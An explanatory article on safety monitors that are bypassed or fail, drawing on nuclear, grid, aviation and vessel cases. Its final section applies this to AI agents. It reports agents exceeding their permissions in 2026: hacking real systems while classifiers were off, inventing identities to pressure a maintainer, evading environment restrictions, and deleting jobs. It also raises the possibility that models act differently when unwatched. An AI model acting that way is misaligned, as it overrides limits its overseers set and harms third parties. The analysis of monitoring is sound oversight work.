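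Operators of a power grid cannot shut it down when their monitoring fails, because that would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. North American reliability standards instead require them to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if another line or power station failed. If their software is not working, they can do the assessment by hand or ask a neighbouring control centre to do it. In 2003, the Midwest grid coordinator's analysis program was out of service for almost four hours, long enough to miss seven such assessments in a row. Operators who miss the deadline today break the rule, but the grid keeps running.

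Airlines have a minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft, which shows what may be broken at departure. Common repair limits are three, ten and 120 days, and some items have limits of their own. When the time runs out, the aircraft stays on the ground. The list can also restrict the flight itself. For example, an airliner without a working weather radar may not normally leave if forecasters expect thunderstorms on its route. The list resembles the nuclear rule on startup more than the rules for a running reactor, because an aircraft at the gate is already in a safe place. If the radar fails in flight, the pilots follow other procedures.

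| What is missing | Time allowed | Meanwhile | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor shutdown channel | Usually 72 hours, or a calculated limit of up to 30 days | The other channels keep voting | Trip the channel, or reach hot standby within 6 hours |
| Both startup neutron detectors | None | – | Open the shutdown breakers immediately |
| Important control-room displays at a reactor | 15 minutes | Staff use other indications | Declare an alert if the reactor has tripped or emergency cooling has started |
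| Fire alarm in a building | 4 hours in any 24 | No set measure | Start a fire watch or evacuate |
| Safety device in a process plant | Set by the company | Compensating measures | Take the planned action, such as a shutdown |
| Analysis software for a power grid | 30 minutes between assessments | Use another centre or manual methods | Operators are in breach, but the grid keeps running |
| Item on an airliner's equipment list | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | Flight restrictions or extra procedures | The aircraft may not depart |

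### Do the limits allow too much?

The time limits for nuclear plants have become much longer. Operators of Westinghouse reactors once had one hour to trip a failed channel, then six, and now have 72. Tests have also become less frequent. NRC's *Issue 112* describes a proposal to test channels every quarter instead of every month, and the current model interval is 184 days. Limits for equipment other than monitors are following the same trend. For another reactor design, NRC prepared a model application that would allow one train of the containment spray system (one of its parallel sets of equipment) to be out of service for seven days instead of 72 hours.

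The regulator replies that strict limits cause accidents too. Frequent tests and quick trips lead to more false shutdowns, and each one puts the reactor through a sudden change. The NRC expected the quarterly tests to make the shutdown system slightly less available, which raises the risk that the reactor fails to shut down when it must. But it also expected fewer false shutdowns and less core damage from them. The reasoning is sound, but the net effect on risk depends on estimates of rare events, which a plant cannot check against its own experience.

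A fixed limit protects the plant against a series of optimistic repair estimates, but only if the people who gave the estimates cannot extend it alone. Extensions are tempting because each one adds little risk. In the example plant, suppose the 35 hours are over and the technician needs two more. Those two hours add a one in 44,000 chance of an uncaught event, far less than the one in 2,500 risk from shutting down, so it is rational to wait. The same argument applies two hours later if the technician is still not finished.

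The time limits also start when somebody discovers the failure, which may be long after the device failed. If only the 184-day test can reveal a fault, the fault has existed for 92 days on average by the time staff find it. The NRC allows test intervals to run 25% over, so a fault can stay hidden for up to 230 days, far longer than the 72 hours that follow its discovery. Staff find many faults sooner because they typically compare the readings of matching channels every 12 hours. But this comparison does not show whether a channel with a normal reading would trip at the right limit.

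Overlapping outages are a greater weakness. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 90% of the dangerous events at the example plant, so together they miss 1%. If each is out for 72 hours at different times, the outages add about 0.00015 to the risk. If both are out for the same 72 hours, they add about 0.0008, which is 5.5 times as much, even though each outage stays within the same limit.

Overlapping outages are common in a large plant. With 50 monitors that are each out of service 1% of the time, at least two are out together about 9% of the time. Most pairs will protect against different dangers, but some will protect against the same one. At Buncefield, the gauge and the independent switch on the same tank had both failed.

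NRC's model specifications set a separate time limit for each protective function, so several limits can run at once. The rules are stricter within a single function because most of them cover only one failed channel. If a second channel fails, the general rule requires shutdown to begin within an hour. Andrachek, Andre and colleagues at Westinghouse argued for a specific rule for two failed channels in *Justification for a Technical Specification Action for Two Inoperable RTS or ESFAS* (2011). Ten years later, the model specifications still had no such rule for most shutdown channels.

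Plants that calculate their own limits handle overlapping outages better, because each new failure shortens the time allowed. Their staff must also consider whether the remaining equipment could fail for the same reason. The calculated limit still depends on the plant's risk model including the link between the two failures. A simpler safeguard for plants with fixed limits would be a list of monitors that must never be out of service together.

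None of this limits how often a monitor may fail. A device that breaks down ten times a year for 70 hours each time never exceeds a 72-hour limit, but it is out of service for 8% of the year. To limit total downtime, a plant would need a yearly cap as well as a limit for each outage.

### Before staff trust a repaired monitor

A repaired device may still be faulty, and staff who believe it works will stop taking other precautions. The fire watch, lower power or other compensating measure should therefore stay in place until the device has passed its tests.

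NRC's rules for many reactor channels start with the "as-found" setting, the level at which the channel trips before anyone adjusts it. For the high-power channels, the model setting is 109% of full power and the highest allowable value is 111.2%. Suppose the plant accepts a drift of one percentage point, and a technician finds that a channel trips at 110.5%. This is still below the allowable value, but the channel has drifted more than expected, so staff must evaluate whether it is working properly before they return it to service.

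The technician then resets the channel to 109%, within a set tolerance. If that is impossible, the channel counts as failed. Resetting the channel earlier would erase the evidence that it had drifted and might drift again.

The final test should cover the whole path from the sensor to the equipment it controls, including the response time, since a correct signal can still come too late. The test may require putting a tripped channel back into operation before anyone has shown that it works. The NRC allows this under controlled conditions, but only for the test. Someone must then confirm that every test switch and bypass is back in its normal position.

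One successful test is weak evidence that a fault that comes and goes has been fixed. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in about 15 weeks, roughly once a week, and worked normally in between. If such a fault occurs at random, a gauge that nobody has properly repaired has about a 37% chance of going one week without sticking and a 5% chance of going three. Staff would therefore need about three weeks without the gauge sticking, with a second measurement of the tank level throughout, before they could be reasonably confident in the repair.

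## Who may switch a safety monitor off, and can people stand in for it?

Repair deadlines mostly apply to monitors that have broken down. People also switch off working monitors, often for an understandable reason such as a test, and rely on someone to watch instead. Three investigated accidents show how this can go wrong.

### Baltimore, 7 August 2024

VICAR 602, an uncrewed craft about five metres long, was circling at six knots on the Patapsco River in Baltimore during a test. The test crew had switched off the craft's collision avoidance because their observation boat was within the system's detection area.

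The plan called for three observers, but only two were there, and only one of them was an approved operator. At 07:57 both were distracted. At 08:00 the craft cut a rowing scull in half, moments after the rower had jumped into the river. At 08:01 an intern on the observers' boat heard a scream and stopped the craft.

A scull travelling at six to seven knots covers about 550 to 650 metres in three minutes, so the scull could have been more than half a kilometre away when the observers' attention lapsed, and the river may have looked safe. If one of them had looked around every 30 seconds, they would have had about five chances to see it coming.

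The US Coast Guard identified five causal factors: the observers did not stay attentive, the crew was smaller than planned, the testers did not keep to the location and procedures they had proposed, the collision avoidance was off, and the rower did not keep a proper lookout. Rowers face backwards, so they need to turn round often. But a rower who saw a small motorboat would have had no reason to think nobody was steering it.

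Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reprints advice that the Coast Guard issued in January 2026. The Coast Guard advised owners to review their operators' training and consider setting a minimum number of observers. Owners should contact the captain of the port, the local Coast Guard commander, as early as possible and send a written plan with a test schedule and safety measures. They should also notify the Coast Guard before and after testing. They should immediately report any departure from the plan and explain how they will manage the risk, especially when collision avoidance is off.

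The advice is voluntary and doesn't specify how many observers are enough. It also allows for tests that require collision avoidance to be off. In Baltimore, it was off because of where the observers' own boat was positioned. Keeping that boat further away, or programming the craft to ignore only that boat, might have allowed the system to stay on.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

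The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems.

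Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than seven metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than the software allowed, the system delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and expected the driver to act in a real emergency, but the car gave no warning during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

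The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It therefore recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the one-second pause, the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

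The pause made the collision worse, but the software's late recognition of the danger mattered more. Even if the car had started braking as soon as the software recognised the danger, at about 70 km/h, it would have slowed by just 13 km/h in the remaining 1.2 seconds, because Uber's software limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have slowed by about 26 km/h and still hit her at about 44 km/h.

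Volvo simulated the crash and found that its own system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it specified the pedestrian function only up to 69 km/h, about the speed of the car. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it, which gives the result some independent support.

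The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the collision, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

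The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber argued that a new tablet had made the recording easier.

The cars also had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's recordings before the crash.

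By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved the genuine technical problems behind the bypass. It had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so Volvo's systems could stay on. Uber also returned to two people per car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for the airspace. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, technicians in Zurich were changing how the control centre divided its airspace. To do this, they disconnected the main radar computer from the controllers' screens and switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

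The screens ran in a backup mode that could not show the usual visual warning when two aircraft were on course to pass too close. A memo told controllers to expect the backup mode but did not mention that they would lose this warning. No instruction mentioned the telephones. The controllers had not read the documents, but the BFU thought this made little difference because the documents did not explain the effects.

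Two controllers were on duty. Soon after the work began, one went to rest, a usual practice on quiet nights that management had tolerated for years. The other had to watch two screens at separate workstations, each with its own radio frequency. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft. Management had sent a coordinator, and a technical system manager had stayed on, but nobody had told the controller what they were there to do.

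The crew of a delayed Airbus then asked for an approach to Friedrichshafen. The controller tried several times to telephone the airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault. While he dealt with this, he did not notice that the Tupolev and the Boeing were at the same altitude and approaching each other at right angles.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:00 | The visual warning would have appeared in Zurich, judging by its settings |
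| 21:33:24 | A collision alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe makes the first of eleven failed attempts to call Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | Last chance for a normal descent to keep the required separation |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance systems on board tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's computer issues an audible warning, which nobody in the room hears |
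| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The first time listed in the table is an estimate. The visual warning normally appeared two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, and the audible warning sounded when they reached that distance. With the visual warning, the controller would have had about 49 seconds to give the instruction in time.

A working telephone line could also have helped. Karlsruhe first tried to call 73 seconds before the controller told the Tupolev to descend. If he had answered and given that instruction by 21:34:00, the Tupolev, descending at a normal 1,000 feet a minute, would have been about 900 feet lower when the on-board systems intervened. This is slightly less than the required vertical separation of 1,000 feet, but the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

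The bypass was only part of the cause. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend and kept descending when their on-board system signalled them to climb. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their on-board systems. BFU also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on using these systems.

### Fewer people when more were needed

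In all three accidents, an organisation had removed a technical safeguard and had fewer people watching than it had once considered necessary.

| | Baltimore | Tempe | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Collision avoidance | Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Visual conflict warning and direct telephone lines |
| Reason | Observers' boat was in the detection area | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Planned work on the computer systems |
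| People watching | Two instead of three | One, previously two | One, with a second resting |
| Their attention | Both distracted | On a television show | On another aircraft |

These decisions were easy to accept because nothing went wrong at first. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but this didn't show that drivers were paying attention, because their attention mattered only in the rare cases when the car missed a hazard.

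The causes of inattention also differed. The driver in Tempe broke a clear rule, so discipline might have helped. It would have done little for the controller in Zurich, who was working hard on a legitimate task and needed a colleague at the other screen.

Three accidents cannot show how often people successfully stand in for a monitor, because successful tests rarely lead to an investigation. Experiments give a better idea of how well people do this.

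### How attention declines

Radar operators in the Royal Air Force were missing faint signals on long watches, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the service. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Occasionally it made a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Their performance changed little over the remaining hour.

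The participants knew they would see a signal every few minutes. A person standing in for a collision-avoidance system may see no real emergency in a year, so their attention may be worse than in the experiment. But a boat is easier to recognise than a slightly longer step on a dial.

Automation can make the decline worse by giving people a reason to trust it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The NTSB cites this and other research in concluding that people are very poor at monitoring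 automation, and adds that they notice failures less often when failures are rare.

People who supervise several remote vehicles have similar trouble. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had volunteers spend four hours supervising simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, the volunteers were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to concentrate declined over the session.

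Adding a second observer helps less than it would if the two were distracted independently. In that case, two people who are each distracted 10% of the time would both be distracted only 1% of the time. But observers who share a boat and a task are especially prone to common-cause failures, in which one event distracts them both. For example, they may start talking to each other or both turn to the same broken screen. Having them watch from different places helps, as does making one of them responsible only for the lookout.

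### Time to take over

An observer who notices a hazard still needs time to understand it and act. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at about 113 km/h. The drivers were prompted to take control when there was no immediate danger. Those who had been watching the road typically took about four and a half seconds, and those who had been reading took about six. The slowest took more than 25 seconds.

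Drivers in an emergency usually react faster, so these times overestimate how long someone would take to respond to a pedestrian in the road. They are more useful for planning an orderly handover. The times also vary between drivers, so a system that allows only as long as the typical driver needs will give slower drivers too little time.

The stopping-distance formula for blind corners also works here, except that the delay before braking is now the time the observer looks away (a) plus the time they take to act (t). At speed v and with braking b, the vehicle needs a distance of

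v × (a + t) + v² ÷ (2b).

Suppose an observer replaces the collision-avoidance system on the harbour ferry and needs five seconds to act. The ferry slows by 0.1 metres per second every second.

| Longest look away | Distance needed at 2 knots | Distance needed at 4 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 m | 36 m |
| 10 seconds | 21 m | 52 m |
| 1 minute | 72 m | 155 m |
| 3 minutes | 196 m | 402 m |

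At two knots, the collision-avoidance system needs only ten metres of space, less than even a careful observer needs. If nobody is allowed within 25 metres, an observer who never looks away for more than ten seconds can replace the system at two knots but not at four. The distance needs to be larger for moving boats, since they may be heading towards the ferry.

An observer ashore also has to allow for delay in the video and control link. The Dutch study of remote sailing allowed three minutes even for a captain already on board. If a person needs more time than is available, the vehicle has to slow down or the monitor has to stay on, however attentive the observer is.

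### When a human watch works

Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. So did people who were told after each signal whether they had caught it. These results suggest rotating observers every 30 minutes and giving them regular feedback.

Giving observers no other work also helps. In the experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of the automatic system's failures. An observer who also has to log test results is in the same position as the volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel.

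Observers don't need perfect concentration if the hazard develops slowly. In the study of uncrewed vehicles, the second-best volunteer was distracted almost a third of the time but scored only 1% below the best. He switched his attention back to the vehicles often enough to help when needed. This pattern of attention suits a ship in open water with no traffic for miles, but not a car at 70 km/h, where a hazard may appear and become unavoidable within four seconds.

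People are usually much better at responding to an alarm than at finding the hazard themselves. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted the driver that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. In Karlsruhe, a controller was trying to contact Zurich 12 seconds after an alarm sounded. An organisation that has to switch off an automatic braking system should therefore try to keep the system's warning on. In Tempe, Volvo's warning would have given the driver 2.5 seconds of warning instead of 0.2.

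Managers can test a human watch as they would any other standby device. Airport security software, for example, adds fictional weapons to X-ray images and records whether the screener reports them. During a test of the ferry, a colleague could steer a small boat towards the edge of the safety zone, without entering it, at an unannounced time. If the observer doesn't call out within ten seconds, the ferry test stops. This check would measure the observer's attention directly and give them something to find.

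A trained observer can therefore be a useful temporary substitute for a safety monitor if they have one task, regular relief and enough time to respond. The evidence does not support leaving one person alone for hours to catch rare failures that require a response within a second or two.

### How to approve a bypass

A bypass needs clear rules because the people who want it often benefit from it immediately, while the danger may fall on somebody else. Suppose engineers want to test the ferry's thrusters near a quay. The quay would trigger the collision-avoidance system, which would keep reversing the thrusters. They might fill in the following permit:

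| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The quay would trigger the system and interrupt the thruster test |
| Scope | Collision avoidance off on the side facing the quay only |
| Approval | Duty safety manager, who is not part of the test team |
| Compensating measures | One observer with a stop button and no other task, a guard boat, a 25-metre safety zone and a top speed of two knots |
| Before the start | Observer tests the stop button, and the guard boat confirms that the zone is clear |
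| Expiry | After 30 minutes the ferry stops, and staff switch the system back on and test it |
| Status | Red banner on every operator's screen and a flashing light on the ferry |
| Notice | Harbour control, the rowing club and the next shift |

Having to write down a reason forces the team to consider whether it needs the bypass. In Baltimore and Tempe, a different boat position or radar frequency might have made the bypass unnecessary. A team that does need one can often switch off less of the monitoring. The ferry, for example, needs to ignore the quay but can still detect boats on its open side.

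The person who approves the bypass should know what the monitor protects against, have the power to refuse, and have no stake in finishing the test on time. In Zurich, staff had planned the computer work and issued written instructions, but nobody had given the controllers a list of the warnings and telephones they would lose. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight employees of the air traffic company, including three managers and the leader of the maintenance project. A court convicted four of the eight in 2007.

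Independent approval can take too long in an emergency. If a faulty sensor keeps stopping the ferry in a ship's path, the operator needs to override the sensor immediately. A company can allow this for a few minutes, with an automatic record and a call to the safety manager straight afterwards. Without such an exception, operators may find an unofficial way to disable the system and not report it.

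Compensating measures have to be in place before anyone switches the monitor off, and the bypass must end if one of them is lost. If the plan requires three observers and one does not arrive, the test should not begin. In Zurich, the computer work should have paused when the second controller left. Many organisations check staffing when a job starts, but someone also has to watch for changes until it ends. The same principle applies to fire watches. Under IMO's rules for autonomous ships, governments should consider abnormal situations when they set staffing levels.

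An automatic expiry protects against forgetfulness. A timer could have restored the automatic runs that the Midwest grid coordinator's analyst forgot about in 2003. But switching a monitor back on automatically can also cause trouble. If the ferry's system came back on beside the quay, it might reverse the thrusters while engineers were working near them. For this ferry, it is safer to stop the test at the deadline and have somebody restore the system. Staff who need longer should apply again, so that an approver can check whether the observer is tired or conditions have changed.

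Everyone who might rely on the missing monitor has to see the status display. A note in a briefing room is easy to miss, and a controller who has read it may forget it an hour later. In Zurich, the screen could have shown "No visual conflict warning" where the warning normally appeared. The display should also show all active bypasses together, so a manager can notice when two of them remove protection against the same danger. Without the conflict warning and the telephone lines, the Zurich controller lacked two independent ways to learn about the collision course.

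People outside the organisation may also need to change what they do. If Zurich had told Karlsruhe about the telephone work, the two centres could have agreed on another line and tested it beforehand. Karlsruhe had a public telephone number for Zurich, but its staff had no time to try it after the alarm sounded. With notice, the rowing club in Baltimore could have avoided the test area or sent a coach in a motorboat. Some people, such as a pedestrian in Tempe, never receive notice, so on a public road the compensating measures have to protect people who know nothing about the test.

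## Do these practices carry over to AI agents that work on computers?

AI laboratories also switch off safeguards for tests, usually to measure what a model can do without them. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and using websites. In 2026 several agents exceeded their permitted limits while a monitor was off, missing or wrongly set up.

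The example here is an invented agent that pays a company's invoices. It compares each invoice with the order, sends the money through the bank's website and marks the invoice as paid.

### What watches an agent

Four kinds of monitor might watch the invoice agent. A classifier, usually a second AI model, checks each action before it happens and might block a payment to an unknown account. Another model reads the reasoning the agent writes as it works. A network filter allows connections only to the bank and known suppliers, and a person approves any payment above £1,000.

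Some monitors check only a sample of activity, after it has happened. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that this kind of after-the-event monitoring of internal traffic at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers all the reasoning output from common agent set-ups, but only 25% of the potentially impactful actions of common coding agents and 0.2% of other traffic that uses tools.

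A 0.2% sample gives each action a one in 500 chance of review, so it would almost certainly miss a single harmful action, such as deleting a database. If the harm takes 500 actions and the sampling is random, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sampling can reveal a long attack or recurring harmful behavior, but often only after the damage has occurred.

### When a monitor is unavailable

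If the classifier that checks payments crashes, the company has four choices.

| Response | What the invoice agent does | When it works | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops before its next action | Nothing is half finished | A payment has gone out but the agent has not recorded it |
| Queue | Prepares payments and holds them | A delay costs little | Staff later release the whole backlog unchecked |
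| Fewer permissions | Sorts invoices but cannot pay them | The remaining tasks are harmless | The agent can still send customer data elsewhere |
| Continue unwatched | Pays as before | Mistakes are small and reversible | One wrong payment is large |

The company could settle this in advance with an operational envelope that lists which monitors each action requires. Sorting invoices might require none, while sending money requires both the classifier and the network filter. If the classifier crashed, the agent would have to stop sending money but could keep sorting invoices.

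OpenAI and Anthropic have explained what some of their monitors do when they raise an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for evaluations that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to the post, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks because they lacked a monitor, while it built a similar classifier. At the end of August, some environments were still waiting for an updated version of the classifier and others for a manual review.

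OpenAI used reduced permissions for some of its work that month. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many other workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to upgraded environments.

### Eleven months without a filter

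One of Anthropic's monitors was also off for almost a year without the company knowing. Anthropic pays outside contractors to chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges.

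A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the classifiers and the log of what they flagged, so no record showed that anything was wrong. FirstEnergy's operators had faced the same problem in 2003, when the lack of alarms made the grid look healthy. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic published a risk report without considering the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards with another model. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but nobody read the millions of other conversations, so the finding depends on how well the model recognised dangerous ones.

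A regular proof test could have exposed the fault much earlier. Staff would use every route to the model to send a harmless request that the classifier should block, then check that it was blocked and logged. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

ai.rud.is describes another case, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use, so there was no record to search. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm it.

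### Hacking tests on the live internet

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

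Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would take such actions in a new run, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

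In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, but it did not replace them with a live monitor. The testers of VICAR 602, the craft that hit a rowing scull in Baltimore, had at least planned for three observers. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. If the permission had expired with each new model, AISI would have had to decide again.

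In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected. Anthropic had relied largely on this one safeguard. Before each run, a program could have tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the exercise if it succeeded. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

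The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Instead, Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since found a January incident that it had missed for about seven months.

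According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic has since run its new live monitors on the incidents and reports that they catch the behaviour reliably, although it already knew about these cases. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model look more closely at the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

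### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's tests had not predicted. In one case it was told to post results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results on the public website.

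OpenAI paused access and changed how it monitored the model. The existing controls checked each action separately, so they could allow every step of a sequence that led to an unacceptable result. The new monitor checks the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

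Testing a repaired safeguard on the faults that defeated the old one is good practice, but this test was weaker than a proof test on a tank. A technician can raise the tank's float by hand every time, while the model may not have attempted the same action when OpenAI repeated the situation. OpenAI also doesn't report a detection rate. Another weakness is that the user, who wants the task finished, decides whether to resume. For sensitive work, a second person should decide.

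In August OpenAI paused more of its work after linking its agents to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and finding early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says these developments made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring across all stages of training. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the changes included a system that monitors each piece of the model's output as it is generated and escalates concerns.

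Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The strictest controls applied to Astra and other hacking-related work. Some of Astra's training and tests already met the new standards.

### Is an agent easier to stop than a ship?

A stopped agent does not drift like a ship or block a fire engine like a car. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, while a reactor usually has six hours to reach hot standby. It therefore makes sense for many agents to stop immediately if a monitor fails, as coal-cutting machines do. The main drawback for a developer is delay, which can also hold up safety research, so OpenAI gave priority to moving such research into secured environments.

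But an agent that stops partway through a task can cause errors. If the invoice agent halts after sending a payment but before marking the invoice as paid, the next agent may pay it again. In its fallback state, the agent should therefore start no new work, finish or reverse the current payment, and record what it has done. If the fault suggests that the agent itself is misbehaving, the company should cut its access immediately and have a person check the last few payments.

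Stopping an agent doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already seen them and used the method. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Ending the run would not have removed the package from those systems.

Agents also act too quickly for a person to catch each mistake. As with the ferry's observer, the delay is the longest look away (a) plus the time to act (t). If g is the time between the agent's actions, the agent can take up to

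(a + t) ÷ g

actions before the observer stops it. If the observer looks away for up to a minute, needs 30 seconds to respond and the agent acts every five seconds, that is 18 actions. In the hour that AISI needed, an agent at that speed could take 720.

Requiring approval before each action avoids this problem but creates a queue like the one for Waymo's remote assistants. If a company had 100 invoice agents, each acting every five seconds, and its classifier failed, people would have to approve 1,200 requests a minute. Five reviewers who each need a minute per request could handle five a minute, fewer than the 12 that a single agent makes. People can replace the classifier only if the company first restricts the agents to a few actions that need approval.

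### Agents that may behave differently when unwatched

The Buncefield gauge stuck just as often whether or not anyone was watching it. An AI model can behave differently when it detects signs that somebody is testing or watching it. If it does, its record under observation would be a poor guide to how it behaves unobserved.

Suppose a company monitors a share s of its agents' sessions. Agents misbehave in a fraction m of the monitored sessions and a fraction u of the others. The overall rate is

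s × m + (1 − s) × u.

If the company monitors 5% of sessions, and agents misbehave in one in 10,000 of those but one in 1,000 of the rest, the overall rate is about one in 1,050. An estimate based only on the monitored sessions would be almost ten times too low.

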